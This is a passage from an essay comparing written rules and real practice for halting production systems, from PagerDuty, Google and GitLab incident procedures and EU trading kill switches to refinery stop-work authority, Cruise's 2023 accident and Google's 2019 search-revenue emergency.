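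On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had more warmth and more ways to adjust their style. The percentage probably understates how many people cared, because most users had no paid subscription and could not choose GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own copies before the deadline.

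This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access through the API. In May the company gave 90 days' notice that it would retire another ChatGPT model, o3, and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

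## Who has the written right to halt a production system?

The engineer at the invented shop could roll back the checkout because the shop's rules gave her that right. Real companies and regulators have written similar rules, but these differ on who may act, on what grounds, how much that person may stop, and who may overrule the decision. Many also treat a release still on its way to customers differently from a system already serving them, so an engineer may be allowed to hold back next week's version but not to touch the one that is failing now.

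### Command during an incident

Many technology companies borrowed their incident rules, including the role of incident commander, from the Incident Command System, which firefighters in the United States developed around 1970 to coordinate large crews.

PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting on-call engineers, publishes its own rules for handling incidents. According to PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, the commander of a major incident outranks everyone on the call, including the chief executive, and the commander's decisions are final. Anyone with the right training can do the job, even an intern. Commanders don't need deep technical knowledge because they don't repair anything. They ask the experts on each service for options and their risks, choose one, and check for strong objections. Then they assign the task to one person with a time limit.

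Under PagerDuty's script for incident commanders, an executive can overrule the commander only by openly taking responsibility for the whole incident. In its example, an executive tells everyone to stop what they are doing and roll back. The commander asks, "Do you wish to take over command?" If the executive says yes, the commander announces the handover and the executive runs the response. If the executive says no, the commander asks for no further interruptions and may remove the executive from the call.

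This works only if the executives have agreed to it. PagerDuty's *Incident Response Training Course* (2018) warns trainees not to surprise their chief executive with the rule. The trainer, who once worked in the airline industry, doubted that airlines would accept it.

Starting a response takes much less authority than directing one. Any PagerDuty employee can trigger the major-incident process at any time, and interns have done so in their first week. By 2018 the company had counted only two false alarms, far fewer than it had feared, and both were reasonable given what people knew at the time.

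Once a commander is in charge, the on-call engineer has less freedom. An engineer usually handles a small incident alone. In a major one, that engineer normally joins the call as the expert on the affected service, according to PagerDuty's *Different Roles*, and the 2018 course teaches that nobody should act unless the commander says so. This stops engineers from making conflicting changes, but a rollback may have to wait for a commander. PagerDuty once made the first person to join the call the commander. People then waited about ten minutes to join because nobody wanted the job, so the company now leaves the role to trained staff.

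Google gives the engineer on duty more authority by default. According to *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's reliability workbook, the person who declares an incident usually becomes its commander and holds every role they have not delegated. In *Adventures in SRE-land*, Newson (2017) describes commanding an incident during a first stint as primary on-call engineer. Newson checked each step with a more experienced colleague, the team traced the fault to a release that was still rolling out, and rolling it back ended the incident.

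The right to stop a release is less useful if colleagues can restart it too easily. On 22 May 2017, a developer on call for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, saw that devices were fetching voice-recognition data every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the new release, which had reached 25 per cent of users. The team linked the problem to a known bug, obtained a higher limit on requests, and resumed the release. But the bug was not the main cause. When the release reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, the devices exceeded the limit again, and users lost half their requests that weekend. Google concluded that the team should have waited until it fully understood the cause. Nobody had challenged the developer's right to stop the release, but the team had no rule about what it had to establish before resuming it.

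### Blocking a release and reversing one

GitLab has separate rules for blocking a new version and for removing one that is already live. According to *Deployments*, a page in its public handbook, GitLab.com receives several updates a day. Each goes first to a canary stage, and a release manager then promotes it to the main site by hand.

Anyone at the company can block that promotion. Declaring an incident at one of the top two of four severity levels blocks it automatically, and staff can set the block by hand for lesser incidents. While the block is in place, new versions still reach the canary stage and most database changes still go ahead. Release managers may override the block after consulting the on-call engineer.

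At GitLab, only release managers can carry out a rollback. A single package may contain several hundred changes, and after a rollback nothing new can be deployed until a fix is ready. GitLab normally considers a rollback only for incidents of the two highest severities, and it advises staff to check first whether turning off a feature flag would be enough.

At GitLab, an on-call engineer who is sure that the latest release broke the site can stop the next release, but needs a release manager to roll back the faulty one. *Availability Improvement*, a publicly available internal proposal written after two incidents, asks whether on-call engineers can start a rollback and adds, "If not, why not?" It suggests halting a deployment automatically if monitoring opens an incident during it, and rolling it back automatically if the incident opens just afterwards.

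The restriction makes sense because a release manager is better placed to judge the harm of going back to the old version (c in the earlier decision rule). Here, much of that harm falls on teams whose work the on-call engineer may know nothing about. But reaching a release manager takes time, which adds to r, the length of the rollback. If it takes 20 minutes, a 10-minute rollback becomes a 30-minute one, and the threshold in the original example rises from 0.13 to 0.30. The engineer would then need to be more than twice as confident that the release was at fault.

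Release managers also decide how long a rollback remains possible. Some database changes run separately after a deployment, and once they have run, the site can't return to an earlier version. Release managers start these changes by hand on most days and postpone them when they want to keep the option of rolling back.

GitLab's *Incident Management* gives the on-call engineer one power to use on her own. She may block individual users "without requiring further permission" during a severe incident that is affecting users more widely. She must leave a note explaining why, and a colleague contacts the user if the activity was not abusive. If a whole part of the site has to be blocked, the handbook recommends bringing in an incident manager. GitLab thus gives her sole authority over an action that affects few people and is easy to undo, and involves more people as the effects grow.

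### Freezing releases when the error budget runs out

Under an error budget, releases stop when failures exceed a set limit. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9 per cent SLO allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. A partial outage uses up the budget more slowly. When one payment in five was failing at the invented shop, each minute used a fifth of a minute of budget, so a full budget would have lasted 216 minutes.

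*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), Google's model policy for an imaginary game, sets an error budget of about 40 minutes of complete outage over four weeks. If the service exceeds it, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs, until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes, requires a postmortem. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

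Thurgood's policy commits the team to a freeze but doesn't give any one person the job of imposing it. In Tipton and Bramley's example in *Applying the Escalation Policy* (2018), which draws on a real Google team's policy, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. If the 90-day budget runs out as well, the engineers ask executives to assign more developers to reliability.

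The two policies can treat the same outage differently. Suppose that half of all requests fail for an hour because another team released a faulty version of a service that this one depends on. The outage uses up the equivalent of 30 minutes of full downtime, about 70 per cent of a 30-day budget. If everyday errors use up half the budget, the service is over its limit and Thurgood's policy requires a freeze. Tipton and Bramley deliberately favour the pace of development, so their policy would let releases continue if the other team had found the cause and the reliability engineers thought it unlikely to recur. Their policy relies more on the engineers' judgement, which gives developers more room to dispute the decision.

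A release freeze limits the risk from new changes but doesn't help customers already affected by a fault. Tipton and Bramley imagine a fault that makes 0.15 per cent of requests fail, one and a half times what the SLO allows. The on-call engineer receives a ticket after about five days. The first fix goes live on day 16 and doesn't work, and by then two weeks of daily releases have made a rollback impractical. Engineers freeze releases on day 20, when the 30-day error budget runs out, and turn to executives on day 60. The service returns errors throughout, though a rollback on day one might have removed the fault.

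### Kill switches in trading law

Regulators have gone further for automated trading, where a faulty program can lose a fortune in minutes, as Knight Capital's did. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one source without stopping the others. Cancelling orders can't reverse trades that have already gone through, so the power is most useful in the first few seconds.

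Firms asked whether this meant a single button. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them at once. The regulation lets each firm choose who makes that decision.

It does require that compliance staff either have direct access to the kill functionality or be able to contact, at all times, somebody who does. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders. While the firm is trading, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control team that doesn't report to that trader. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the staff on watch must take remedial action where necessary. The firm must also test its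 emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in time. GitLab's on-call engineers likewise depend on being able to reach a release manager when they need one at night.

The European Commission also regulated starting and restarting. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. If a trading strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must automatically disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar rule at Google Home would have made one person accountable for resuming the release.

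Shutting down an algorithm can itself disturb a market, so firms must plan for an orderly shutdown and test the plan every year. National supervisors have not applied the rules uniformly. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing in February to make their supervision of governance, testing and the checks that firms run before sending an order more consistent.

The United States relies more on automatic limits. Its market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like errors or duplicates. It does not require a kill switch. The broker must have direct and exclusive authority over these controls, though it may assign some checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

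An automatic limit doesn't depend on anyone having the confidence to stop a profitable system, but people still set the limit and can raise it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms' common failings. Some had no adequate procedure for approving changes to a limit during the day, or for restoring the original limit after a temporary increase. Others let an exchange set their limits. A limit also catches only the faults its designers expected, so staff still need written instructions for the rest. The SEC found these lacking at Knight.

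### Rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk AI system the power to stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone should get credit. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that overseers can, where appropriate, disregard or reverse the output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

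Article 26 covers the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties cover much of what practical authority requires. The stop button provides access, and training helps the overseer understand the situation. "Support" might include protection, although the Act doesn't specify this. A model that picks products for shoppers is not on the high-risk list, so the invented shop would not have to appoint anyone.

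As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a firm needs to check which date applies to it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have a way to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that they make clear who is responsible for doing so. Each organisation chooses that person.

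AI companies have concentrated on the decision to launch a model. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. A committee of directors can review a launch that the company has planned for weeks, but it is poorly placed to respond on a Sunday night, as OpenAI's staff did when they first changed GPT-4o's system prompt to make the model less sycophantic.

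The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in mid-2025 also covered models already in use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say over deployment. If a deployed model turned out to have dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, the company would replace it with a less capable one. That amounts to a rollback, but it depended on a formal assessment of the model's capabilities. The policy was not designed for the kind of fault that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025.

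### The engineer on duty

The table compares the main rules. "Open" means that the text leaves the matter unsettled.

| Rule | Who may act | Trigger | What stops | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty: incident command | A trained commander | A major incident | Whatever the commander chooses | Only someone who takes command |
| Google: incident command | By default, whoever declares the incident | An incident | Whatever the commander chooses | Open |
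| GitLab: block | Anyone at the company | An incident, automatically if severe | New versions on the main site | Release managers, after consulting the on-call engineer |
| GitLab: rollback | Release managers | Normally a severe incident | The version now running | Open |
| GitLab: user block | The on-call engineer | A severe incident with wide effects | Individual users' access | Open |
| Thurgood: freeze | The team | Four-week error budget exceeded | All but the most urgent changes | The chief technology officer, in a dispute |
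| Tipton and Bramley: freeze | Reliability engineers | 30-day budget spent, cause unknown | Releases | Open |
| EU trading regulation | The firm | An emergency | Any or all unexecuted orders | Open |
| US market access rule | The broker's automatic controls | An order over a preset limit | That order | Open |
| EU AI Act | Overseers whom the user organisation appoints | A risk or a faulty output | The high-risk system | Open |

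Few of these rules give a specific power to the engineer who receives the alert. GitLab's on-call engineer can block users, and Google's becomes commander by declaring an incident. Google's *On-Call* describes a new reliability team whose written guidelines require the engineer on duty to mitigate first. Before joining the rota, its members practised rolling back a faulty release, moving traffic away from a group of machines and blocking unwanted requests. The EU's trading regulation gives duties to the staff on watch but does not specify whether they may use the kill functionality themselves. The US rule assigns its only personal duty to the chief executive.

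Protection for people after they halt a system is rarer still. At Google, it comes mostly from blameless postmortems. Newson recalls a review meeting at which an engineer tried to take the blame for an incident, and the person in charge replied, "we don't do that here." The new reliability team also knew that colleagues would still regard them as competent if they asked for help. Both examples concern people who made a mistake or needed advice, not an engineer who halts a healthy system and costs the company a day's sales. The closest thing she has to a guarantee is Hilton's promise that nobody at Google will ask why an engineer rolled back.

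Thurgood states that a freeze is not a punishment for missing the target, but this assurance protects teams, not individuals. PagerDuty's commander can remove an executive from the call, but the rules don't restrict what that executive can later write in the commander's performance review. EU trading law makes the risk control team independent of the trader it monitors, so the trader can't discipline its members for speaking up. The law doesn't similarly protect an employee who cancels every order and turns out to be wrong.

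A company could close most of this gap with two sentences in its handbook. The first would let the on-call engineer roll back or switch off a given system whenever she reasonably suspects it is harming users. The second would forbid managers from holding a mistaken halt against her if she recorded what she saw.

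## Do on-call engineers use the authority they are given?

Written authority to halt a system protects customers only if the on-call engineer uses it, and no published study appears to count how often engineers roll back on their own, ask permission first or are refused. Sillito and Kutomi observed in 2020 that academics had not widely studied incident response, and their tables show how each incident ended but not who approved the decision. Responders in only one of the seven deployment failures from their interviews assumed the release was at fault and rolled it back without investigating first, and the rollback worked. Responders in the other six may have lacked permission or confidence, or wanted more evidence.

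### What professionals know about halting AI systems

ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Of these, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32 per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent said it would take longer. The full results, in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), also show that 39 per cent did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

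These answers show what respondents know about shutdowns, but nobody timed one, so those who expected to finish within an hour may be wrong. Most respondents probably never go on call, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might work for a firm whose engineers can switch off the model in two minutes. But audit and governance staff would normally check that a shutdown procedure exists and works. If they have never heard of one, it may never have been tested.

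Respondents were also unsure who would be accountable for serious harm caused by an AI system. Twenty-eight per cent named the board or executives, the most common answer, and 20 per cent did not know. An engineer at a firm where this is unclear would have trouble knowing whose support she needed before halting the system.

### An outage at Etsy

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) studied how engineers made decisions during an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace. On 4 December 2014, in the busy weeks before Christmas, the site stopped showing users a personalised homepage and fell back to a general list of trending items. Allspaw used process tracing, which reconstructs what people saw, thought and did as events unfolded. The evidence included chat transcripts, alerts, the times of code changes, and logs of the graphs engineers had looked at. Allspaw also interviewed the engineers,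 using cues to help them remember.

According to a detailed summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), reports of trouble began at 1:06 pm, and eight engineers responded. At 1:18 they noticed that requests for the homepage's sidebar had become much slower, and a minute later they were discussing whether to turn the sidebar off. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to one closed shop. Etsy's blog linked to that shop, and because the site did not store the resulting error message, it repeated the failed request every time someone loaded the page. At about 1:40 a member of the blog's infrastructure team joined them, and they decided to take down the blog post. Between 2:00 and 2:15 they restored the sidebar without its blog section and lifted a temporary hold on new releases.

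Allspaw identified four rules of thumb in their work:

- Look first for a link between the fault and a recent software change.
- If there is none, widen the search to any cause that anyone can imagine.
- Follow the lead that comes to mind most easily, because it resembles a recent incident or a difficult one from the past.
- When changing code to end the incident, rely on a colleague's review more than on automated tests.

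Twice the engineers released a change before its tests had finished. Nearly everything they did was meant to reduce the harm and stabilise the site, in line with the norm of mitigating first. They decided on most changes to the live site together, so in practice the group held the authority. Agreement was easy to get at lunchtime on a working day, but an engineer on duty at three in the morning would have to wake somebody to get it. The fault also didn't follow a software release, so the case can't show whether any of the eight engineers would have rolled one back alone.

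Later research has also focused on how responders work together. Maguire's *The Secret Lives of SREs* uses 62 cases from four organisations to examine the burden that coordination places on a team during an outage. Wettick's *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations* (2024) examines what leads responders to call in others, and argues that individuals can rarely manage surprises alone. An engineer who calls for help may also end up asking for permission.

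### Willing to halt, but unable

In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, a talk published in June 2026, Lexmond describes deciding to reverse a change and then being unable to do so. Lexmond, now a production engineer at Meta, had approved a colleague's change to a service at a company the talk does not name. About ten minutes after the change went live, another team lost the measurements it used to spread traffic between regions, and some regions became overloaded while others sat idle. Lexmond suspected the change was the cause and announced in the incident chat that he would reverse it "just in case".

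Lexmond did not ask for permission to reverse the change, and he had no proof that it was to blame. But the company had replaced its tools, and he could not use the new ones. His first request for help was lost among many other messages. He then asked a colleague by name, who reversed the change, and the whole incident lasted about half an hour. Lexmond had the information and confidence to act, but he lacked the access that practical authority also requires.

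In an earlier and much worse incident, engineers hesitated because they doubted that a halt would work. Servers were overloading one after another, and after six hours only about 40 per cent of requests were succeeding. The responders discussed a "nuclear option" of blocking all traffic, restarting the service and letting users back in slowly. They tried it in two regions, and both failed again. Then one of the system's original designers changed the way servers reported their health so that traffic spread evenly, and recovery began within five minutes. The engineers' doubts were sound, but someone who counted only unused halts would have mistaken those several hours of hesitation for timidity.

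### Stop-work authority

Researchers have better figures from the oil, gas and chemical industries, where many companies give workers a written right to stop a job. The United Steelworkers, an American trade union, defines this stop-work authority in its guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) as the right to halt unsafe work until workers, union and management are satisfied that the hazard is gone.

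In 2010 a consulting firm, the RAD Group, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, EHS Today, 2011) reports that 97 per cent worked under a policy that let them stop unsafe work. On average, respondents saw three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 39 per cent of them. About a quarter said that when they held back, it was usually because the other person would become angry or defensive, and a fifth said intervening would make no difference. Both groups had some grounds for their view, since people reacted defensively to 27 per cent of interventions and carried on regardless after about a fifth.

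The survey relies on workers' own estimates, and the RAD Group sells training, so it had an interest in finding that employees lack the skill to intervene. Few respondents blamed their supervisors, but Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions another survey in which many employees feared retaliation. *Recognizing inhibiting forces can help employees intervene in unsafe acts* (Maldonado, 2014) reports a later talk in which the firm's director gave further reasons why people don't intervene, including pressure to keep producing, deference to authority, and the tendency of people in large groups to leave it to someone else. The survey did not test these three explanations, but accident investigators have found examples of each.

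The clearest example is in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015). On 6 August 2012 a pipe began to leak at a refinery in California, and the unit kept running while workers stripped insulation from the pipe. Several of them were uneasy and some recommended a shutdown, but none formally used their right to stop work. One worker gave his opinion and walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another questioned the job, heard from a manager that it was an emergency, and gave up because "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself". The pipe then ruptured. The fire endangered 19 workers and sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital, according to the agency's announcement, *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

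Workers at the same refinery had stopped jobs over skipped steps, bad weather and missing protective equipment, but they found it much harder when the decision was whether to shut down a whole unit. After an earlier fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in 1999, managers said the workers should have stopped the job. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that stopping a job can mean contradicting a supervisor's direct instructions while contractors and equipment stand by at great expense.

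The right to stop work can also belong to the wrong people. Five workers died in 2007 when solvent caught fire in a tunnel at a hydroelectric plant. United Steelworkers notes that the contract gave the right to stop work to the plant owner's staff but not to the contractor's crew inside the tunnel. An on-call engineer who can't roll back without a release manager is in a similar position, though not in danger.

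The Board investigates accidents, so it mostly sees cases where nobody stopped the work in time. California's 2017 refinery rules could produce a more representative sample. They let the operator in charge of a unit shut it down over a process hazard without asking management, and let every other employee recommend a shutdown. The employer must document both. A software company that kept the same records for rollbacks could count how often its engineers asked for one and how often somebody refused.

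### Crews that stop all the time

Stopping work doesn't have to be difficult. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of fieldwork at a water company, including shifts with six repair crews. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it to another crew. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half their jobs, in whole or in part.

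Crews seldom thought of stopping a job as a safety decision. A crew might stop because it lacked the right tools or expected the job to outlast the shift. It told the dispatchers what the job needed and did not have to convince anybody. Written checklists had much less influence, and the researcher saw only one case in which a checklist requirement led a crew to stop. Crews thought nobody could meet some of the requirements, so stopping would only have passed the same problem to the next crew.

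However, the crews felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water, and they carried on if a job was urgent and no other crew was free. Rolling back is therefore like handing a job to another crew, because customers still get their service by another route, while shutting down a service that has no fallback is more like leaving a burst main with no one to repair it.

### Sacrifice judgments

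David Woods, who studies how organisations cope with surprises, uses the term "sacrifice judgment" for a decision to give up output for safety before the danger is certain. A pilot makes one by abandoning a landing because a storm might reach the runway. If the flight ends safely, the delay looks unnecessary, even if it prevented a crash. Havinga and colleagues cite Woods's argument that organisations must support people who stop work for safety, even if they turn out to be wrong.

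The invented shop's numbers support Woods. Suppose its engineers roll back ten times, each time with a probability of 0.2 that the release is at fault. That is above the original example's threshold of 0.13, so rolling back is the right decision every time. On average, two of the rollbacks work and save 347 payments each, while eight don't and lose 53 each. Together the ten decisions save 270 payments, but eight of them look like mistakes afterwards. If a manager reprimanded the engineers for those eight, they would learn to wait until they were almost certain, and the shop would lose more payments.

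Maguire and Hebert (2025) write in *Navigating Tradeoffs in Software Failures* that there is very little emphasis on teaching engineers to assess trade-offs and make the sacrifices a failure requires.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The oil industry survey asked about colleagues' unsafe behaviour, and intervening meant confronting someone in person, so its 39 per cent figure should not be used to estimate how often on-call engineers use their authority. An engineer can roll back a release while its author is asleep, although Visser's experience shows that this may only postpone the confrontation.

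A refinery worker who stops a job is trying to prevent harm that has not yet happened, possibly to herself. An on-call engineer usually acts when customers are already suffering, so she seldom doubts that there is harm, even if she is unsure of the cause. She also risks less by acting. A rollback may take ten minutes, and Hilton regards it as a normal first step. Shutting down a refinery unit can be very expensive, and the Chemical Safety Board treats stop-work authority as a last resort when other protections have failed.

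For these reasons, engineers are probably more willing to roll back a broken checkout than refinery workers are to shut down a unit. Deciding whether to halt a ranking model that may be doing slight harm is more like the refinery workers' decision, because halting has a definite downside and the danger is uncertain.

### What makes the right usable

When criteria for a halt are set in advance, people don't have to argue for one during an emergency. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board prefers such criteria to stop-work authority because responders have to decide only whether the event meets them, not how dangerous it is. Chevron wrote a procedure of this kind for leaks after the Richmond fire. The Board bases its preference on its analysis of accidents and gives no results from Chevron's procedure. Lexmond is introducing thresholds at which a software incident is declared automatically, partly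 because new colleagues may not feel confident enough to declare one themselves.

A written policy can also help by giving workers a reason they can cite for stopping. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping depends on the surrounding conditions as well as on individual willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues, participants in those groups valued having such policies to cite.

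The evidence for rehearsal is mixed. A drill would probably have shown Lexmond that the tools had changed, and his team now trains new members by working through past incidents, an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. But that is one engineer's experience. Airlines have long trained crews to challenge their superiors, and some of these courses made people more assertive during exercises, but Havinga and colleagues report that such training as a whole has not been found to improve safety. Rolling back is a more concrete skill than assertiveness, so practising it may carry over better to a real emergency, but nobody seems to have measured this.

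Support for blameless review comes mainly from engineers' accounts. Lexmond says that some companies cut people's bonuses for declaring an incident, so staff there describe a total outage as a bug fix. The company in his second story instead sent him and the engineer who wrote the faulty change their favourite drinks. The team that had lost its measurements changed its own system to keep using the last known values, and when the measurements vanished again three weeks later, customers noticed nothing. This shows that a review without blame can lead to a useful repair. Without a comparison between companies that blame and companies that don't, it is harder to say whether blameless review also makes engineers quicker to halt a system.

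Letting people stop work without having to justify a false alarm has the best support, because Havinga and colleagues watched water crews do it. Operators knew that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it. Lexmond's team at Meta applies the same principle, marking a mistaken incident as a false positive with a short explanation and no penalty. United Steelworkers wants this protection in contracts, and its model text rules out discipline or loss of pay even if the hazard did not exist. The union gives no figures on whether workers with such contracts stop more often. The water crews also had colleagues who could take over, and they kept working on urgent jobs when nobody was available. A promise not to punish false alarms may therefore be less help to an engineer who can only stop the harm by switching the service off.

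## Who decides when a halt would cost revenue?

An engineer may be able to stop a fault only by switching off a profitable service that an executive wants left on. Company rules may name who decides, but Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) argues that control also depends on who has the information. The paper defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less and wants roughly the same result will usually accept the subordinate's recommendation for fear of choosing something worse.

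An on-call engineer needs practical authority, which is stronger than real authority. Real authority lasts only as long as her superiors know too little to overrule her.

### How information shifts control

In the model, a superior has probability E of learning what every option is worth, and a subordinate has probability e. Suppose the superior is an executive at the invented shop and the subordinate is the on-call engineer. An informed executive picks the option he prefers. If only the engineer is informed, he accepts her choice, so she has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If he can judge 30 per cent of incidents and she can judge 80 per cent, she controls 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of the decisions. If the shop then gives him a live revenue display and a place on every incident call, and E rises to 70 per cent, her share falls to 24 per cent, although no rule has changed.

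She also has less reason to investigate. In the model, she stops when the burden of further effort exceeds the gain she expects from it, and that gain is proportional to 1 − E. The executive's new knowledge cuts that gain by more than half.

The engineer may even prefer to withhold information that would help the executive investigate, because it would make him more likely to choose for himself. Aghion and Tirole show that she gains by sharing it only if the average fraction of the benefit she wants that his preferred option would give her is larger than e, her chance of being informed. If e is 80 per cent and she expects his choices to give her only 30 per cent of that benefit, she does better to withhold the information.

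In a real outage, unlike in the model, nobody learns the value of every option. The engineer sees error rates and can better estimate p, the probability that the latest change is at fault, while the executive sees revenue and can better estimate c, the harm of going back to the old version. The executive may feel well informed even though he knows only what a halt would cost.

In the model, superiors also investigate less and approve more when a decision is urgent. This should favour engineers during an incident, but only if executives aren't already involved in the response.

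### Cruise's decision to keep driving

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had its most serious accident on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

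The crash happened at 9:29 pm. At 3:45 am, a director posted in the incident channel that the car had moved again after the collision. By 6:25 am, the chief operating officer, Gil West, had told six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. At a 12:40 pm meeting, about 15 hours after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them. Vogt and West decided the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

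Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which gave their argument some weight. But one injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. The engineers also knew why the car had moved. Cruise later explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one, and the cars' programming let them travel up to 100 feet after a collision to find a safe place to stop. Any car in the fleet could make the same mistake, however rarely.

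California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere, more than three weeks after its staff raised the idea. According to Fortune (2023), the company said it had decided to "proactively pause" operations to rebuild public trust.

Vogt and West cited the safety data, not lost fares, as their reason. But Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, and its leaders had spent the night fighting news stories that blamed its car for the first collision. Grounding the fleet would have made that harder. They did not need to rely on the engineers' recommendation, because the top executives were among the more than 200 employees who had joined the online response. Cruise's written instructions defined a role for an incident commander, but one interviewee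 told the lawyers that staff had "aborted" the instructions because they required too much manual work.

### A rollback to raise revenue

Executives sometimes press for a rollback because it would bring in money. In February 2019, Google's advertising leaders declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling short of its target. *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), the message announcing it, listed slow growth in the number of searches as one cause and Google's browser, Chrome, as a possible contributor. The leaders asked the search and Chrome teams for urgent analysis. The emergency would end only when revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and new advertising products were on schedule.

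Google normally keeps its search engineers apart from the advertising business. But during a seven-week "Code Yellow" emergency in 2019, it reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why searches had slowed, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). In March, the head of search, Ben Gomes, complained that his team was "getting too close to the money" (Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*).

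Emails from the following weeks, used as evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google, show that executives did discuss a reversal (Dischler, 2019, *Re: Important SQV Update*). SQV refers to the volume of searches. The dispute was over a change to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months. The advertising team had approved the change before launch, and it had reduced searches by as much as Google expected.

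After discussing a rollback at a meeting at the end of April, Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team asked to postpone it. He wrote that everyone agreed the rollback would make the browser worse for users, some of whom had seen the old design in a test and called it a bug. The Chrome team had also found other ways to increase searches. Nick Fox, another executive, doubted that the change mattered much to users and thought Google could find better ways to spend the money it was giving up.

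On 3 May Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, asked whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback". He feared that without one, sales staff would miss their quota for the second quarter running and investors would punish the company. He had held back from pushing harder to avoid sending the message that Chrome was changing because advertising needed revenue. The emails end without a decision. At the trial, Google called Gomes to testify about improvements he had made to search.

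Everyone in the exchange had much the same information but disagreed about how much it mattered. The address bar worked as intended, so Hilton's rule for faulty releases gave no reason to reverse it. In the decision rule, the lost revenue was h and the worse browser was c, the reverse of the usual case with a profitable ranking model. A handbook that lets people demand a rollback should therefore specify what kind of harm justifies one, because a missed sales target may count as "a serious problem".

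### A limit on lost revenue

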